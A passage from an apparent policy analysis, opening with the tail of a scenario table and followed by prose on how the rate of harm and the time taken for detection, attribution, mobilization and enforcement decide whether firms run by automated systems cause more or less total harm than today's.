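| As above | 16 years | 2.4 times |
| Harm occurs at the same rate as before | 16 years | 0.8 times |
| Attribution and mobilization don't slow down | 12 years | 1.8 times |
| The firm keeps quiet, so public detection still takes 8 years | 23 years | 3.45 times |
| Harm doubles every four years in both cases, from a starting rate three times as high | 16 years | 1.45 times |

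The rate of harm matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Automated firms could cause less harm than today's if their systems reliably refused dangerous instructions. If harm continues at a constant rate until it is corrected, and the stages take as long as the first table shows, automation reduces total harm only if it raises that rate by less than 25 percent. If the rate triples, correction has to take less than six years and eight months for total harm to fall. If detection takes one year and enforcement takes two, attribution and mobilization together have to take less than three years and eight months, compared with nine years before automation.
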